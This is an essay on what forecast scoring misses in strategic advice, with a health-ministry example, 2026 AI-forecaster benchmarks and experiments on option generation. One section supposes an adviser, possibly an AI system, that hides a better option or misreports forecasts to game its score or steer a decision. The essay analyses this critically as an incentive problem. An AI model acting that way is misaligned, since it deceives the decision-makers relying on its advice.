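# What forecast scores miss in strategic advice: inventing options, framing the problem and noticing neglected questions

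## How a strategic question becomes a set of scored forecasts

Strategic advice is help with decisions that are large, uncertain and hard to undo, such as whether a government should regulate an industry or a company should enter a new market. The adviser may be a consultant, a civil servant or an AI system. It is hard to tell good advice from advice that only sounds good, because the results take years to appear and depend heavily on luck. One way to judge advice more reliably is to identify the claims about the future that it depends on, give each a probability, and compare the probabilities with what happens.

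The psychologist Philip Tetlock started scoring political experts' forecasts in the 1980s. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts that the experts did barely better than random guessing, and that Tetlock later found a small group of people, whom he named superforecasters, who did much better. Tetlock used forecasts to find out who had good judgement. Questions that nobody can answer yet are a fair test of that, because a fluent explanation earns no credit. People now put forecasting questions to AI systems for the same reason.

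### What forecasts contribute to a decision

Consider a health ministry worried about cyberattacks on hospitals. Software makers publish fixes for dangerous flaws in their products, hospitals are slow to install them, and attackers get in during the delay. A textbook analysis of the ministry's decision has five parts:

- An objective. The ministry wants fewer than 10% of hospitals to be running software with known critical flaws 30 days after a fix appears.
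- Options, meaning courses of action it could take. It is considering grants to pay for the work, a legal deadline, and no action. These three make up its menu.
- An uncertain event, here whether hospitals meet the target.
- Probabilities. The true chance of success is 40% with grants, 35% with a deadline and 20% with no action.
- A rule for choosing. The simplest is to take the option with the best chance of success; a fuller rule also counts what each option costs.

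The example stipulates the true chances, which nobody in a real ministry would know, so that readers can check what a scoring system rewards.

Forecasters supply only the probabilities on the list, and even perfect probabilities do not determine the choice. Suppose the ministry values success at 100 points and deducts 3 points more for the drawbacks of grants than for those of a deadline. Grants then score higher, 37 to 35. If it deducts 8 points more, the deadline scores higher, 35 to 32. No later event will show that 100 was the right value for success or that 10% was the right target.

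### From a broad question to narrow ones

Ministers ask questions like "Will our hospitals be safe from cyberattack?" No one could score an answer, because "safe" has no agreed test and the question has no end date. Forecast decomposition breaks such a question into narrow ones that events will settle. *Issue Decomposition* (2022), a short guide from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public crowd-forecasting programme, describes one procedure. The company Cultivate Labs developed the method from analytic techniques that US intelligence agencies use.

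The guide presents the method as a combination of two older practices. Scenario planners sketch several possible futures and plan for each, which helps people think but can leave them with too many futures to act on. Forecasters assign probabilities to specific events, but their accuracy falls the further ahead they look. Tetlock and Peter Scoblic had proposed in *Foreign Affairs* combining the two by writing clusters of near-term questions whose answers give early signs of which scenario is coming.

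The work runs from the top down. The hospital entries below are illustrations.

| Level | What it is | In the hospital case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strategic issue | The broad question | Will hospitals fix dangerous flaws fast enough? |
| Driver | Something that directly moves the issue | Hospitals' capacity to install fixes |
| Sub-driver (optional) | One element of a driver | The supply of IT security staff |
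| Signal | A metric or event that shows how the driver is trending | The number of unfilled IT security posts |
| Forecast question | A specific, falsifiable question about the signal | Will the health service report fewer than 500 unfilled IT security posts on 31 December 2027? |

A full decomposition would have several drivers, perhaps including how fast the software makers work and how strict the regulator is, each with its own signals and questions. Much of the work goes into the last row. Even the ministry's target, precise as it sounds, needs further definition before anyone can forecast it. The question writer has to specify which hospitals count, who will scan their systems, which list defines a "critical" flaw, and whether the 30 days run from the maker's announcement or from when a hospital could download the fix.

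Analysts then combine the forecasts, a step the RAND Forecasting Initiative calls recomposition. The result may be a dashboard, a written summary or a single index. Managers and subject experts advise on how the separate forecasts relate to one another, so recomposition depends on judgement, as does the choice of drivers at the start, and only the questions between these two steps are scored.

### Conditional forecasts

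A forecast of unfilled posts describes the ministry's circumstances, but to decide whether to pay grants, the ministry needs conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if a stated event happens or a stated option is taken. The 40%, 35% and 20% in the example are conditional forecasts. The blogger Scott Alexander argues that such forecasts matter more than ordinary ones because they inform policy decisions directly (Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*), though AI systems have so far been weaker at them.

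The ministry will take only one option, so at most one of its three conditional forecasts can be checked against an outcome. Prediction markets, where people bet on events, have the same problem and must refund every bet whose condition isn't met.

The other difficulty is that a conditional forecast may not measure the condition's effect. In Alexander's example, a forecaster may rightly expect a bad economy if the opposition wins the next election, because a bad economy would make the opposition win. Likewise, if the ministry pays grants only in years when hospital budgets are healthy, success will be more common in grant years partly because of the healthy budgets. Forecasters can reduce this problem by adding detail to the condition (grants are paid *and* budgets are flat), but they then have many more combinations to estimate.

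Conditional forecasts can also serve as a way of thinking about a single probability. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, imagines an expert who puts an event U at 10% without much thought. The expert then considers a related event O, and estimates how likely O is and how likely U would be with and without it. The pieces combine by a standard formula:

P(U) = P(O) × P(U if O) + P(not O) × P(U if not O)

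The answer in the example is 13%. This would follow, for example, from a 20% chance of O, with a 45% chance of U if O happens and a 5% chance if it does not: 0.2 × 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.13. The expert now has two incompatible probabilities for the same event and a reason to reconsider. Molly then builds trees of such conditional probabilities.

### Scoring the answers

The usual score is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is certain gets 0 if right and 1 if wrong, while one who answers 50% gets 0.25 either way.

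In the 2026 US Senate race in Iowa, for example, Good Judgment's superforecasters gave the Democrat Josh Turek a 52% chance the day before the vote, while the price on the prediction market Polymarket implied 43%, according to the company's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). Turek won, so the superforecasters' score is (1 − 0.52)² = 0.23 and the market's is (1 − 0.43)² = 0.32. One race proves very little, so forecasters average their scores over many. Across 16 Senate races, the superforecasters averaged 0.086 and the market 0.101, assuming the Democrat won Alaska, which was still counting votes. If the Democrat lost there, both averages would be worse, but the superforecasters' would still be better than the market's.

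Squaring the difference may look like a fussy detail, but it is what keeps forecasters honest. Suppose a forecaster believes that grants have a 40% chance of success and reports some probability q. The Brier score to expect is

0.4 × (1 − q)² + 0.6 × q² = (q − 0.4)² + 0.24

which is lowest when q is exactly 0.4. Reporting 60% would raise the expected score from 0.24 to 0.28, and reporting 0% would raise it to 0.40. Now drop the squaring and score the plain difference. The expected score becomes 0.4 + 0.2q, and the forecaster does best by reporting 0%, which is not what they believe. A scoring formula under which people do best, on average, by reporting their true probability is a proper scoring rule. The Brier score is one. Another common one takes the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. Molly thinks poorly of the Brier score but allows that the two do not often differ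 much in practice.

The 0.24 left over in the formula is the penalty that even a perfect forecaster should expect on a question with a 40% chance. On a question with a 2% chance, the penalty is about 0.02. Scores therefore depend heavily on which questions people ask, and comparing two forecasters who answered different questions requires some statistical correction.

### Does breaking a question up improve accuracy?

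Less is known about whether decomposition improves forecasts than its popularity suggests. A forum post, *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, quotes a 2006 review of forecasting research by Lawrence and colleagues, who found only a few studies comparing decomposed forecasts with a control group of forecasts made whole. Some of those studies favoured decomposition. In one, people who estimated a data series' trend, seasonal swing and random part separately, then combined them, beat people who extrapolated the series as a whole. In another, several special events had disturbed a series at once, and forecasters did better when they estimated each event's effect separately. Lawrence and colleagues also relay a warning that decomposition can do harm when the parts are less familiar than the whole or when the number of judgements tires people.

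The post itself raises the objection that sales curves are very different from political events. For political events, decomposition usually means listing the steps that must all happen and multiplying their probabilities. Five steps at 80% each give 33%. The result will be too low if the forecaster forgets that success at the early steps makes the later ones likelier, or overlooks another route to the same outcome. Critics cited in the post argue that this method reliably gives probabilities that are too low.

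One commenter defended decomposition with the example of sports betting, where estimating a team's chance of winning the World Cup match by match seems the only sensible method. Another noted that people who have to decompose a question also spend longer on it, so even a favourable result may only show the benefit of effort. Overall, the evidence does not support decomposition as a general way to improve accuracy. The better reason to use it in strategic work is that it produces questions that can be scored, which the broad question could not be, and lets others inspect the reasoning.

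### How good AI forecasters are in 2026

Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that an AI forecaster is usually a general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that guides it through a long research process. The best AI forecasters now do about as well as the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, and two ongoing comparisons support this.

ForecastBench is a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock. Half its questions come from public forecasting sites and prediction markets, and software generates the other half from databases of figures such as share prices. On its index, perfect foresight scores 100 and answering 50% to every question scores 50. Harford reports scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for AI models with no special preparation.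 A forecaster would score 68.9 by giving 68.9% to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that did not, which is a Brier score of about 0.097.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system, which ranked highest, writes its own sub-questions before it forecasts, though a whole system's rank is little evidence of how well any one step works. The comparison is weakest on the human side. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, the AI systems have answered different, later ones, and the institute compares the two using an extrapolation that it admits is growing less reliable. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that those superforecasters worked largely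 alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake in the comparison, but its point about teams is fair.

On the market questions, every entrant receives a recent market price. The pseudonymous Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that submitting that price unchanged would score 70.93, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi in August 2026. The benchmark's baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. So ordinary models were getting most of their apparent skill from the market price, while the superforecasters and Cassi improved on it.

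The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the stale baseline by pitting a team of ten professional forecasters against the ten best AI systems on the same new questions each season. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability the AI team gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the professionals gave it (Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*). A score of −20 means, roughly, that the AI team gave the actual outcome 18% less probability than the professionals did. The score was −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer. Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one more than nine times in ten (Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system that summer.

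These systems are also fast. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, estimates that a model can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take him a week. Alexander estimates that the older alternative, hiring a team of superforecasters, costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks per problem. Probabilities used to be scarce in strategic decisions, but for many questions they no longer are. De Neufville thinks the harder problem now may be using them, because a decision-maker with one probability often does not know what to do with it, and still has to work out what would change it and explore many alternatives.

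## Why a forecast score gives no credit for a new option or a better question

Someone else writes the questions a forecaster answers, chooses the options and decides what counts as success. The score measures only the forecaster's answers, so an adviser gets no credit for thinking of a better option or seeing that a ministry is asking about the wrong thing, useful as that is. Changing the formula would not help, because scoring formulas take only forecasts and outcomes as input.

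### What goes into a score

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write a scoring rule as a function S(P, y), where P is a forecast that assigns probabilities to a set of possible outcomes and y is the outcome that occurs. That set must be defined before the forecast is made. For the health ministry, the possible outcomes are "hospitals meet the target" and "hospitals miss it". The proposal "Hire a central team to install the fixes" does not give a probability for either outcome, so the function cannot take it as an input.

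To compare two forecasters, Waghmare and Ziegel average each one's scores over the same n questions:

average score = (1/n) × [S(P₁, y₁) + S(P₂, y₂) + … + S(Pₙ, yₙ)]

The score depends only on forecasts and outcomes, so two advisers who give the same forecasts on the same questions get the same score, whatever else they tell the ministry.

What the ministry gains from advice depends on something else. If it takes the option with the best chance of success, then

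chance of success = the highest chance among the options on the menu

Better forecasts can at most help the ministry find the best of its existing options, while a new option can be better than all of them.

A different proper scoring rule would not give credit for a new option or a better question, because all of these rules take the same two inputs, a forecast and an outcome. The choice of rule does still matter. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, and that statisticians have designed rules that emphasize particular outcomes.

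Forecast scores do reward some kinds of insight. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) explains that if two forecasters both make the best use of what they know, the one with extra information can expect the better score under a strictly proper rule, where only reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. An adviser who notices that a big software maker is about to install fixes automatically will therefore forecast the ministry's target more accurately and get credit for it. An adviser who thinks of the central team, a fourth option, gets no such credit, because the ministry's three forecasts are each conditional on its taking one of the three listed options, and the existence of a fourth does not change any of them.

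Decision theory has long had the same gap. In *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (1983), the psychologist Charles Gettys wrote that most of the theory starts from problems in which somebody has already specified the options, the relevant uncertainties and the possible results. He attributed this to the theory's origins in economics. A decision that is optimal in the model can be poor in reality if the model leaves something out.

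### Two advisers to the health ministry

Suppose the ministry consults two advisers. Adviser X forecasts the three options perfectly. Adviser Y forecasts them less well but proposes a fourth option, a central team that goes round installing the fixes. This option's true chance of success is 60%.

| | True chance | Adviser X | Adviser Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grants | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Deadline | 35% | 35% | 30% |
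| No action | 20% | 20% | 15% |
| Central team | 60% | Does not mention it | Proposes it |
| Expected Brier score on the first three | | 0.209 | 0.214 |
| Ministry's best chance of success | | 40% | 60% |

Calculating these scores requires the unrealistic assumption that the ministry could see how all three original options would have turned out. X makes no errors, so it receives only the penalty that a perfect forecaster should expect, which is p(1 − p) when the true chance is p. That penalty is 0.24 for grants, 0.2275 for a deadline and 0.16 for no action, an average of 0.209. Y's penalty also includes the square of each error (0.01, 0.0025 and 0.0025), which raises the average by 0.005.

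X is the better forecaster, and the score correctly reflects that. Y's errors could even do harm. If the ministry deducts 8 points more for grants than for a deadline, it should choose the deadline. Y's forecasts, which favor grants by 42 to 30, would lead it to choose grants and end up 3 points worse off. But the central team is worth 20 points more than grants before the ministry counts the drawbacks of either, so the ministry would do much better with Y unless the team is very expensive.

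A better question earns no credit either. Suppose Y also asks whether hospitals could keep treating patients during an attack. A hospital could have every fix installed and still have to stop, and the answer might persuade the ministry to spend its money on backup systems. None of this changes the chance of meeting the 10% target under grants, a deadline or no action, so Y's score stays at 0.214.

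### Adding an "other" category

Forecasting questions often include "other" among the possible answers, and the ministry could use it to leave room for ideas it has not had. For example, it might ask how likely it is to adopt some measure other than grants or a deadline by the end of 2027. Y would give a high probability, but that would not tell the minister which measure to adopt. If the ministry then sets up the central team, Y gets credit, as does everyone else who gave a high probability, including people who had no idea what the measure would be.

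A high probability on "other" could at least warn the ministry that its list is incomplete, but people tend to put too little probability there. The best-known evidence is an experiment that Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published in 1978. As *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes, they showed college students a fault tree, a branching diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. Some students saw the full tree, which had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh labelled "all other problems". Other students saw a tree with three of the six branches missing. The researchers warned all the students that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility, and asked them to estimate how many of every 100 starting failures that delayed a trip were caused by each branch.

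Students who saw a shortened tree should have added the missing branches' share to "other". The researchers used the answers of people who saw the full tree to calculate what "other" should have been. They later repeated the study with professional mechanics.

| Group | Missing branches | "Other", full tree | "Other", shortened tree | What it should have been |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
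| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students moved only 16% of the missing branches' share into "other" with one shortened tree and 28% with another. Most of the rest went to the branches they could still see. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. If that carries over to policy, leaving a cause of failure out of a plan makes the whole plan look safer.

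Slovic and colleagues say the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience, were almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of the same effect, likewise found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate but still did not adjust fully.

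It is less clear why people do this. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations: people cannot think of the missing causes, are unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust whoever drew the tree to have included the important ones. Trusting the tree is not foolish, and a minister has the same reason to trust an official list of options, but will be just as wrong if the list is poor.

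One weakness of the fault-tree study is that its correct answers came from other people's guesses, not from records of real breakdowns. In *Hypothesis Generation*, Gettys, Manning and colleagues (1980) at the University of Oklahoma report experiments using a task with known answers. Participants saw which courses a student had taken and estimated how likely the student was to be majoring in each of three named subjects or in any other subject, a catch-all labelled "all other hypotheses". The researchers calculated the true probabilities from 166,858 enrolment records. The overwhelming majority of estimates for the named subjects were too high, which left too little for the catch-all.

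The researchers suspected that people judge a catch-all by what they can think of to put in it. So they asked one group to list possibilities for the catch-all before estimating and showed another group some examples. Both groups overestimated the named subjects by less. In a further experiment, people who had come up with the named subjects themselves overestimated them more than people who worked from the researchers' list. Gettys and colleagues think the people who wrote their own lists may have used up their plausible ideas and had few left for the catch-all. Advisers usually judge lists they wrote themselves, so they may be especially prone to this error.

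Another Oklahoma experiment gave amateurs and expert mechanics written descriptions of faulty cars. Both groups suggested about 3.4 possible causes per car, while everyone's suggestions combined came to 17.8. Participants also estimated the probability that their own list included the true cause. If those estimates had been accurate, the probabilities across the combined list would have added up to 1, but they added up to 5.04. When the university's professional curriculum advisers listed likely majors, their lists had a 51% chance of including the right one, against 48% for non-experts. Listing every subject with at least a 2% chance would have given an 89% chance.

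All these experiments asked for explanations, whereas the ministry is missing an action. (The Oklahoma group studied actions separately.) But people seem likely to misjudge the completeness of both kinds of list in a similar way, so the ministry should not treat a low figure for "other" as strong evidence that its menu is complete. Asking people to list what "other" might include before they estimate it takes little effort and appears to help.

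### Asking many more questions

AI forecasters are fast, so the ministry could ask them about hundreds of measures instead of three. Software could also combine ten known measures, each adopted or not, into 1,024 packages. The ministry should probably do some of this, because a longer list is more likely to include something good. But the packages can contain only measures that someone has already named, and the forecast score gives no credit to whoever writes the best entry on the list.

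A forecast score can even penalise a new option or a better question. Suppose the ministry takes up Y's idea and asks both advisers to forecast the central team's chance of success. If the true chance is 60% and Y forecasts exactly that, Y's expected Brier score on the question is 0.24, because an event with a 60% chance is hard to predict. That worsens Y's average from 0.214 to 0.221. X, who never thought of the team, stays ahead overall with any forecast between about 48% and 72%.

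If each adviser chose its own questions, Y could improve its average score by asking easy ones. Adding nine questions about events with a 2% chance, and correctly giving each a 2% forecast, would lower its expected score from 0.214 to 0.068 without telling the ministry anything useful. Tournament organisers prevent this by giving everyone the same questions or correcting for difficulty. Both methods make the comparison of forecasters fairer, but they also remove any reward for choosing a good question. Correcting for difficulty adjusts for how hard a question was to forecast, which has little to do with how much the answer mattered.

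### Scoring the final result

The ministry could ignore the forecasts and judge each adviser by whether hospitals meet the target. This does reward a new option, because an adviser whose advice leads to a 60% chance of success will, on average, look better than one whose advice leads to a 40% chance.

One problem is delay, because the ministry has to fund the central team, recruit it and send it round the hospitals before there is any result to score. By then the ministers who took the advice may have left, and an AI adviser will probably have been replaced by a newer version. Even an accurate score would come too late to help anyone decide whether to listen to that adviser.

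Luck is a bigger problem. Suppose one country follows X and pays grants, while a similar country follows Y and sets up the team. If their results are independent, there is a 36% chance that only Y's country succeeds, a 16% chance that only X's does, and a 48% chance that both get the same result. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 97 comparable decisions for each adviser. Forecast scores are noisy too. By the same standard, establishing that X forecasts better than Y would take about 1,400 independent questions like the ministry's. A forecaster can answer that many questions, but no ministry makes 97 comparable decisions about hospital security.

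Success would not prove that Y's advice helped, either. If the ministry sets up the team and hospitals meet the target, they might have met it with grants as well. The value of Y's advice is the difference between the outcome with the team and the outcome with grants, but the ministry sees only the first.

Scoring forecasts only on the option the ministry takes can also reward dishonest forecasts. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) describes the general problem. In the hospital case, suppose the ministry will take whichever option gets the highest forecast. If X reports honestly, the ministry pays grants and X's expected score is 0.24. If X instead reports 10% for grants, 10% for a deadline and a truthful 20% for no action, the ministry does nothing. That is the worst option, but X gets a better expected score of 0.16 because its result is the easiest to predict.

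Researchers have proposed several remedies, including choosing partly at random. The ministry would give every option some chance of selection, then divide the score for the chosen option's forecast by that option's chance. On average, this gives the same total as scoring every option, so advisers again get their best expected score by forecasting honestly. But the ministry would sometimes have to do nothing about hospital security because of a random draw. An option that nobody has mentioned also has no chance of selection, so the method cannot reward an adviser for raising it.

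An alternative is to grade all of the advice, not just the forecasts. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) studies payment for reports that contain recommendations, plans and evidence as well as forecasts. The paper's rule is that advice should influence the decision, but no adviser should be able to influence the evidence used to grade its own advice. That evidence might come from a later audit or from tests the adviser has not seen. This makes grading harder to manipulate, though a grader who relies on final results still has to deal with delay and luck.

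The rule also makes it awkward to reward a better question. Suppose Y persuades the ministry that the goal should be to treat patients during an attack, and the ministry moves money from fixes to backup systems. If the ministry keeps grading Y on the old target, Y's insight will probably count against it. But if Y supplies the new target, it helps set the standard for its own grade, so someone else has to decide whether that target is better than the old one. Auditing the results can't settle this, because it depends on what the ministry should want.

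### When the adviser keeps an option quiet

X never mentioned the central team. X may not have thought of it, or X may sell security services to hospitals, expect to earn money from the grants, and have chosen not to bring it up. X's three forecasts and its score of 0.209 would be the same either way. An AI system might likewise omit an option because it didn't think of it or because its training discouraged mentioning it, and the ministry would see the same three numbers in both cases.

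Misreporting a probability is different, because a proper score penalizes it. Experts with a stake in a decision have an incentive to misreport their forecasts to influence the decision-maker, and *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) studies how scoring rules can counter this. If X wanted the ministry to choose a deadline over grants, it would have to claim that grants had less than a 35% chance. Reporting 30% when the truth is 40% adds 0.01 to X's expected score on that question. That is a small penalty, but the ministry can make it matter more to X by tying more of X's fee to the score. If X did this regularly, the misreporting would also become detectable, since events it put at 30% would happen 40% of the time.

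Keeping quiet about the central team adds nothing to X's score, and no multiple of nothing will deter it. Della Penna gives a condition that is enough to keep an adviser honest:

reward for honesty > adviser's interest in the decision + 2Lε

Here ε measures how far the adviser's report can shift the evidence used to grade it, and L measures how strongly the adviser's reward depends on that evidence. When an adviser is deciding whether to mention a new option, a forecast score sets the left-hand side to zero. X therefore does better by not mentioning the central team if it gains anything from the ministry not knowing about it.

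If the ministry asked X whether anything was missing from the list, a dishonest X would say no, but an honest X who had missed the option might well say no too. The Oklahoma participants consistently believed their lists were more complete than they were. To tell the two apart, the ministry would need other evidence, such as X's early drafts or what X recommended to a client when X had no money at stake.

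## How people generate options and how many they miss

An honest adviser who overlooks a good option usually doesn't notice. From 1980 to 1983, Gettys and his colleagues ran 18 experiments for the US Office of Naval Research on how people think of possible actions and their consequences. They measured how many of the options worth considering people came up with, and asked them how many they thought they had missed.

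### A search of memory, then a check

Gettys describes people generating options by searching memory and then checking what they find. Suppose a driver's car won't start on a cold morning. The driver remembers similar mornings and what worked then, such as calling a taxi or taking a second car. If none of that will do, the driver looks for the main difference between the situation and the goal, and searches memory for something that would reduce it. The weak battery turns the engine too slowly, but the house is on a hill, and a car rolling downhill can turn its own engine. The driver then imagines doing this step by step to see whether it would work.

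The researchers called this model tentative and used it mainly as a guide, but they had tested parts of it more directly in their work on explanations. People who had several facts to explain searched memory using only two or three of them, then checked each candidate explanation against the rest. They typically discarded nearly two candidates before reaching one that fitted. They also tended to keep a new explanation only if it was a close competitor to their best one so far, which kept their lists short.

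If this account is right, it also explains why the Oklahoma participants thought their lists of explanations were more complete than they were. To check whether a list is complete, a person has to search the same memory again for missing items. An option that didn't come to mind the first time probably won't the second time either, so the list feels complete. Gettys compared the problem to high blood pressure, which a patient can have without knowing it.

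People can often recognise a possibility that they failed to recall. After participants had listed a student's likely majors, the researchers had a computer suggest more subjects, drawn from other people's pooled answers. The suggestions that participants accepted raised the chance that a list included the right major by nine or ten percentage points, but only to 57% for students and 60% for curriculum advisers.

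### The parking problem

The researchers asked students to imagine that they represented the student body on a committee dealing with the University of Oklahoma's parking shortage, and to write down every action they could think of, good or bad, with no time limit. The results were very similar for a second problem, about a Canadian friend who had run out of money and credit and was barred from working by immigration rules.

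Counting ideas fairly is hard because anyone can produce endless variations on "build a car park". The researchers therefore merged everyone's answers into a tree. The limbs were broad approaches, such as building new facilities or changing the parking rules, and the branches were distinct ways of carrying them out. One group of people judged which actions were feasible, and another rated the utility, or desirability, of each feasible one, with the best action scoring 100.

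The pooled tree is incomplete, since more participants would have added more actions. A student's share of all the good options is therefore no higher than their share of those on the tree, and probably lower.

The typical student listed 11.2 actions. Of these, 4.4 had a positive rating and about 2.5 were rated above 45, the researchers' cut-off for a serious candidate. The tree contained 25 actions above 45, so the typical student's coverage of the good options was about 10%. The ten best were:

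| Action | Rating | Share of students who thought of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Improve the trolley and local transit services | 100 | 7% |
| Build a multi-storey car park | 77.5 | 63% |
| Put more small-car spaces in student car parks | 60 | 7% |
| Have employees park at the Lloyd Noble arena and take the trolley | 60 | 3% |
| Build car parks around the town and shuttle students in | 57.5 | 3% |
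| Cut the price of parking permits for car pools | 55 | 10% |
| Advertise the advantages of bicycles and motorcycles | 55 | 7% |
| Offer more afternoon and evening courses | 51 | 10% |
| Give students some of the service-vehicle spaces | 50 | 3% |
| Use spare areas around fraternities for overflow | 50 | 10% |

The average student thought of 1.2 of these ten actions (the sum of the last column). The multi-storey car park, which the student newspaper was writing about at the time, accounts for half of that.

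If the committee can adopt only one measure, coverage of 10% overstates the loss, because only the best option on the list matters and at least 63% of students had one within 22.5 points of the top. The omissions matter more if the committee can adopt several measures at once, as a parking committee usually can. Even then, as Gettys acknowledges, the ratings of separate actions do not necessarily add up to the value of the whole set. For instance, a new multi-storey car park would reduce the need for a better trolley service.

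The students had little idea how much they had missed. When the researchers repeated the experiment, they asked participants how many good actions they had failed to think of. The typical answer in that experiment and a later study was about three to five, although the tree held more than 20. A few people realised that the possibilities were almost endless.

### Money, time and hints

The students in the first study may not have been trying very hard. About a fifth of the actions they proposed were impractical or fanciful, and the ideas the researchers classed as "flaky" included giving everyone a set of wings. So in the follow-up, the researchers offered one group up to $1 per action, depending on its quality, and another group 50 cents per action regardless of quality. A control group got no bonus and was only asked to avoid frivolous ideas and minor variations.

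The group paid for quality did about as well as the control group. The group paid for quantity did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. All three groups again produced two or three good actions out of at least 25. Larger payments might have done more, but these results do not suggest that laziness was the main problem.

Extra time also did little to broaden the lists. Participants who returned to the parking problem after a week added actions, but most were variations on what they had already proposed. On average, they added only 0.9 new broad approaches, out of six possible.

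Hints helped more, but only if they were general. Once participants said they could think of nothing else, the researchers gave some of them general strategies, such as finding more parking without building more spaces, and others specific examples, such as painting the lines closer together.

| | Branches before the hint | New branches after it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General strategies | 8.2 | 3.4 |
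| Specific examples | 7.2 | 1.3 |

People who saw specific examples mostly produced minor embellishments of them, but those who heard the general strategies found new actions within minutes of saying they had run out. They must therefore have had the relevant knowledge already. Only 10% of students had originally thought of painting the lines closer together, though nearly everyone has squeezed books together to fit one more on a shelf. Training people to analyse the problem first also widened the range of their ideas.

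The options already on a menu may steer people towards similar ones, as specific examples do. In an experiment on explanations, participants guessed what an unknown place was from clues such as unusual smells and short visits. When the researchers suggested a bakery, participants were more likely to add restaurants and flower shops, and when they suggested a dump, participants leaned towards chemical plants and sewage works. The researchers then asked for a place that fitted the clues "for another reason", and the bias almost disappeared among those who could think of one. A health ministry that shows its adviser a menu of grants and deadlines may likewise get back more kinds of grants and deadlines. It could instead ask for an option that would work for a different reason.

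### Talking together and pooling lists

Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming, wrote in 1957 that the average person can think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. The Oklahoma researchers asked groups of four to list a student's likely majors. They compared these groups with "synthetic" groups, made by combining the lists of four people who had worked separately.

| | Chance that the list included the right major |
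| --- | --- |
| One person | 34% |
| Four people talking together | 43% |
| Four separate lists combined | 54% |

The researchers estimated that four people talking together were worth about 1.8 people working separately, so talking lost more than half of the benefit of having four people.

On the parking problem, two people talking together did not do significantly better than one person alone, while two separate lists combined did better than either. The researchers also tested whether hearing someone else's ideas helps without the social side of a meeting. They put two people in different rooms, and a computer passed each person's ideas to the other as they came up. Both participants believed the ideas came from an experimental AI program that was trying to help them.

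These pairs produced 41% more actions than the combined lists, but about two-thirds of the extra actions were minor elaborations of the partner's ideas. They were only 6.9% ahead on the score that takes quality into account, not a significant difference. Seeing ideas from a partner, or from a supposed machine, mostly added length to the lists and did little to improve them.

The health ministry should therefore ask people to write down their options separately and combine the lists before anyone meets. The experiments cover only the listing of options, so a meeting may still be a good way to compare them or win support for one.

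### Why some people do much better

In a typical experiment, the worst participants listed two or three actions and the best listed more than 30. In *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, Engelmann and Gettys (1983) tested whether experts would do better than ordinary students. They asked 12 graduate students in experimental psychology how their own department could keep attracting talented and motivated graduate students. These students knew the subject from daily experience and had good reason to care about it.

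Most participants spent about 90 minutes on the task. When they said they had run out of ideas, the researchers asked them to continue, then had them keep a log of further ideas for a week. The log added only about two ideas per person. The group produced 180 unique actions in total. The average participant contributed 26, roughly twice as many as the students in earlier experiments, with a range of 11 to 63.

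Each graduate student then chose the best 60 actions and scored them for their cost and for their effects on the number, quality and motivation of students. Giving students more money, which ten of the 12 had thought of, was rated highest. This is unsurprising because the raters were students.

Engelmann and Gettys judged the best participant's list remarkably complete, although the average participant had named only 14% of the 180 actions. Their performance score groups similar actions and covers at most ten of them, so a person can score very well while missing most of the pooled list. Such scoring is reasonable for a decision-maker who needs a few strong options, but it is a weaker test of whether an unusual option further down the list has escaped notice.

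To separate expertise from general ability, the researchers gave the same graduate students the problem of the penniless Canadian, about which they had no special knowledge, and compared them with 12 undergraduates. Everyone also took the Alternate Uses test, which asks for as many uses as possible for common objects. Psychologists use it to measure divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different answers to an open question.

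| | Graduate students | Undergraduates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total actions listed | 213 | 127 |
| Average number of broad approaches, out of six | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Average number of branches | 8.0 | 4.9 |
| Median Alternate Uses score | 56.2 | 30.0 |
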